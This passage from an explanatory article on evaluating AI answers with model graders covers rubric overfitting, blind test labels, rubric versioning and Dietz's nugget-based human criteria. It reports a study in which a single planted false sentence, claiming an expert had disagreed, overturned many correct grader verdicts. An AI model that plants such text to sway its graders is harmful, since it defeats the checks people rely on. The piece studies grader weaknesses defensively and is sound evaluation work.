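Giving a grader tools to check the facts doesn't solve the problem either. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied graders that could run code and query databases to see whether an agent had completed its task. They added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Depending on the model and the task, this sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the grader had got right without it. One grader confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly but still failed the agent.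 Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work flipped about one in ten correct verdicts.

A company that regrades a disputed answer should leave the old verdict, the override and the pharmacist's comment out of the grader's prompt. Otherwise, the new grader may seem improved when it is only copying the correction. There is a similar risk if the grader retrieves examples from a library that contains the answer being tested, so the company should remove that answer from the library before testing.

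### Blind test labels and rubric versions

The most important safeguard is a set of blind labels that were not used to write the rubric. The people and models that propose edits can study one set of overrides in detail, but they should never see the test answers. Repeated testing on the same answers can also make a rubric look better than it is. If a company tries 20 equally good rubrics, each 90% accurate, on the same 200 answers, the best could score about 94% by luck. The advantage is smaller if the rubrics make similar mistakes, but the company should still keep some answers for a single final test. To address this problem, Jawad and colleagues limit how much information about the protected test set reaches the rewriting model.

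The company should also keep every version of the rubric, with the overrides that led to each change. If misses rise after an edit, it can restore the old clause and see which overrides prompted the new one. It helps to change one clause at a time and to test each version on answers the old rubric judged correctly as well as on the disputed ones. Meta's experience with older code suggests that a grader revised for current traffic may do badly on the material it was first written for, which is another reason to keep old versions.

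### Letting people write the criteria

Dietz (2026) thinks that blind labelling, though safer than correcting a machine, asks too much of people when they must sum up a long answer in a single score. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz proposes that people instead decide what information an answer must, should or must not contain, while a model only checks whether each piece is there. Dietz calls these pieces "nuggets", a term search-engine researchers have used for two decades.

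In her prototype, the expert reads several answers in random order, without knowing which system wrote them. She highlights important passages or writes notes before any model makes a suggestion. A model then rewrites each note in a standard form, which she can edit. Before she commits to the note, she can see which existing answers it would match, with the relevant quotes, and she changes the wording if it matches too many or too few.

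A pharmacist working this way might write that an answer must warn against combining products with the same ingredient, and must not give a dose above the limit for the person's age. The preview might have exposed the careless clause about leaflet doses if it had included an answer to someone who had already taken cold-and-flu powders. Overrides would also be easier to interpret. If the pharmacist disagrees with the model's finding that an answer contains the warning, the model probably matched the text wrongly. If she agrees that the warning is missing but considers the answer safe, the criterion needs review.

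Dietz presents a working tool and a rationale but doesn't compare the tool's results with those of ordinary corrections. The matching can still go wrong, as Claude Haiku 4.5's reversed label showed. Some safety judgements also depend on how several facts combine, which a list of separate pieces may not capture. A dose that is safe for most adults can be dangerous for one who weighs 40 kilograms, drinks heavily and hasn't eaten for two days, even if the answer contains every item on the pharmacist's list.
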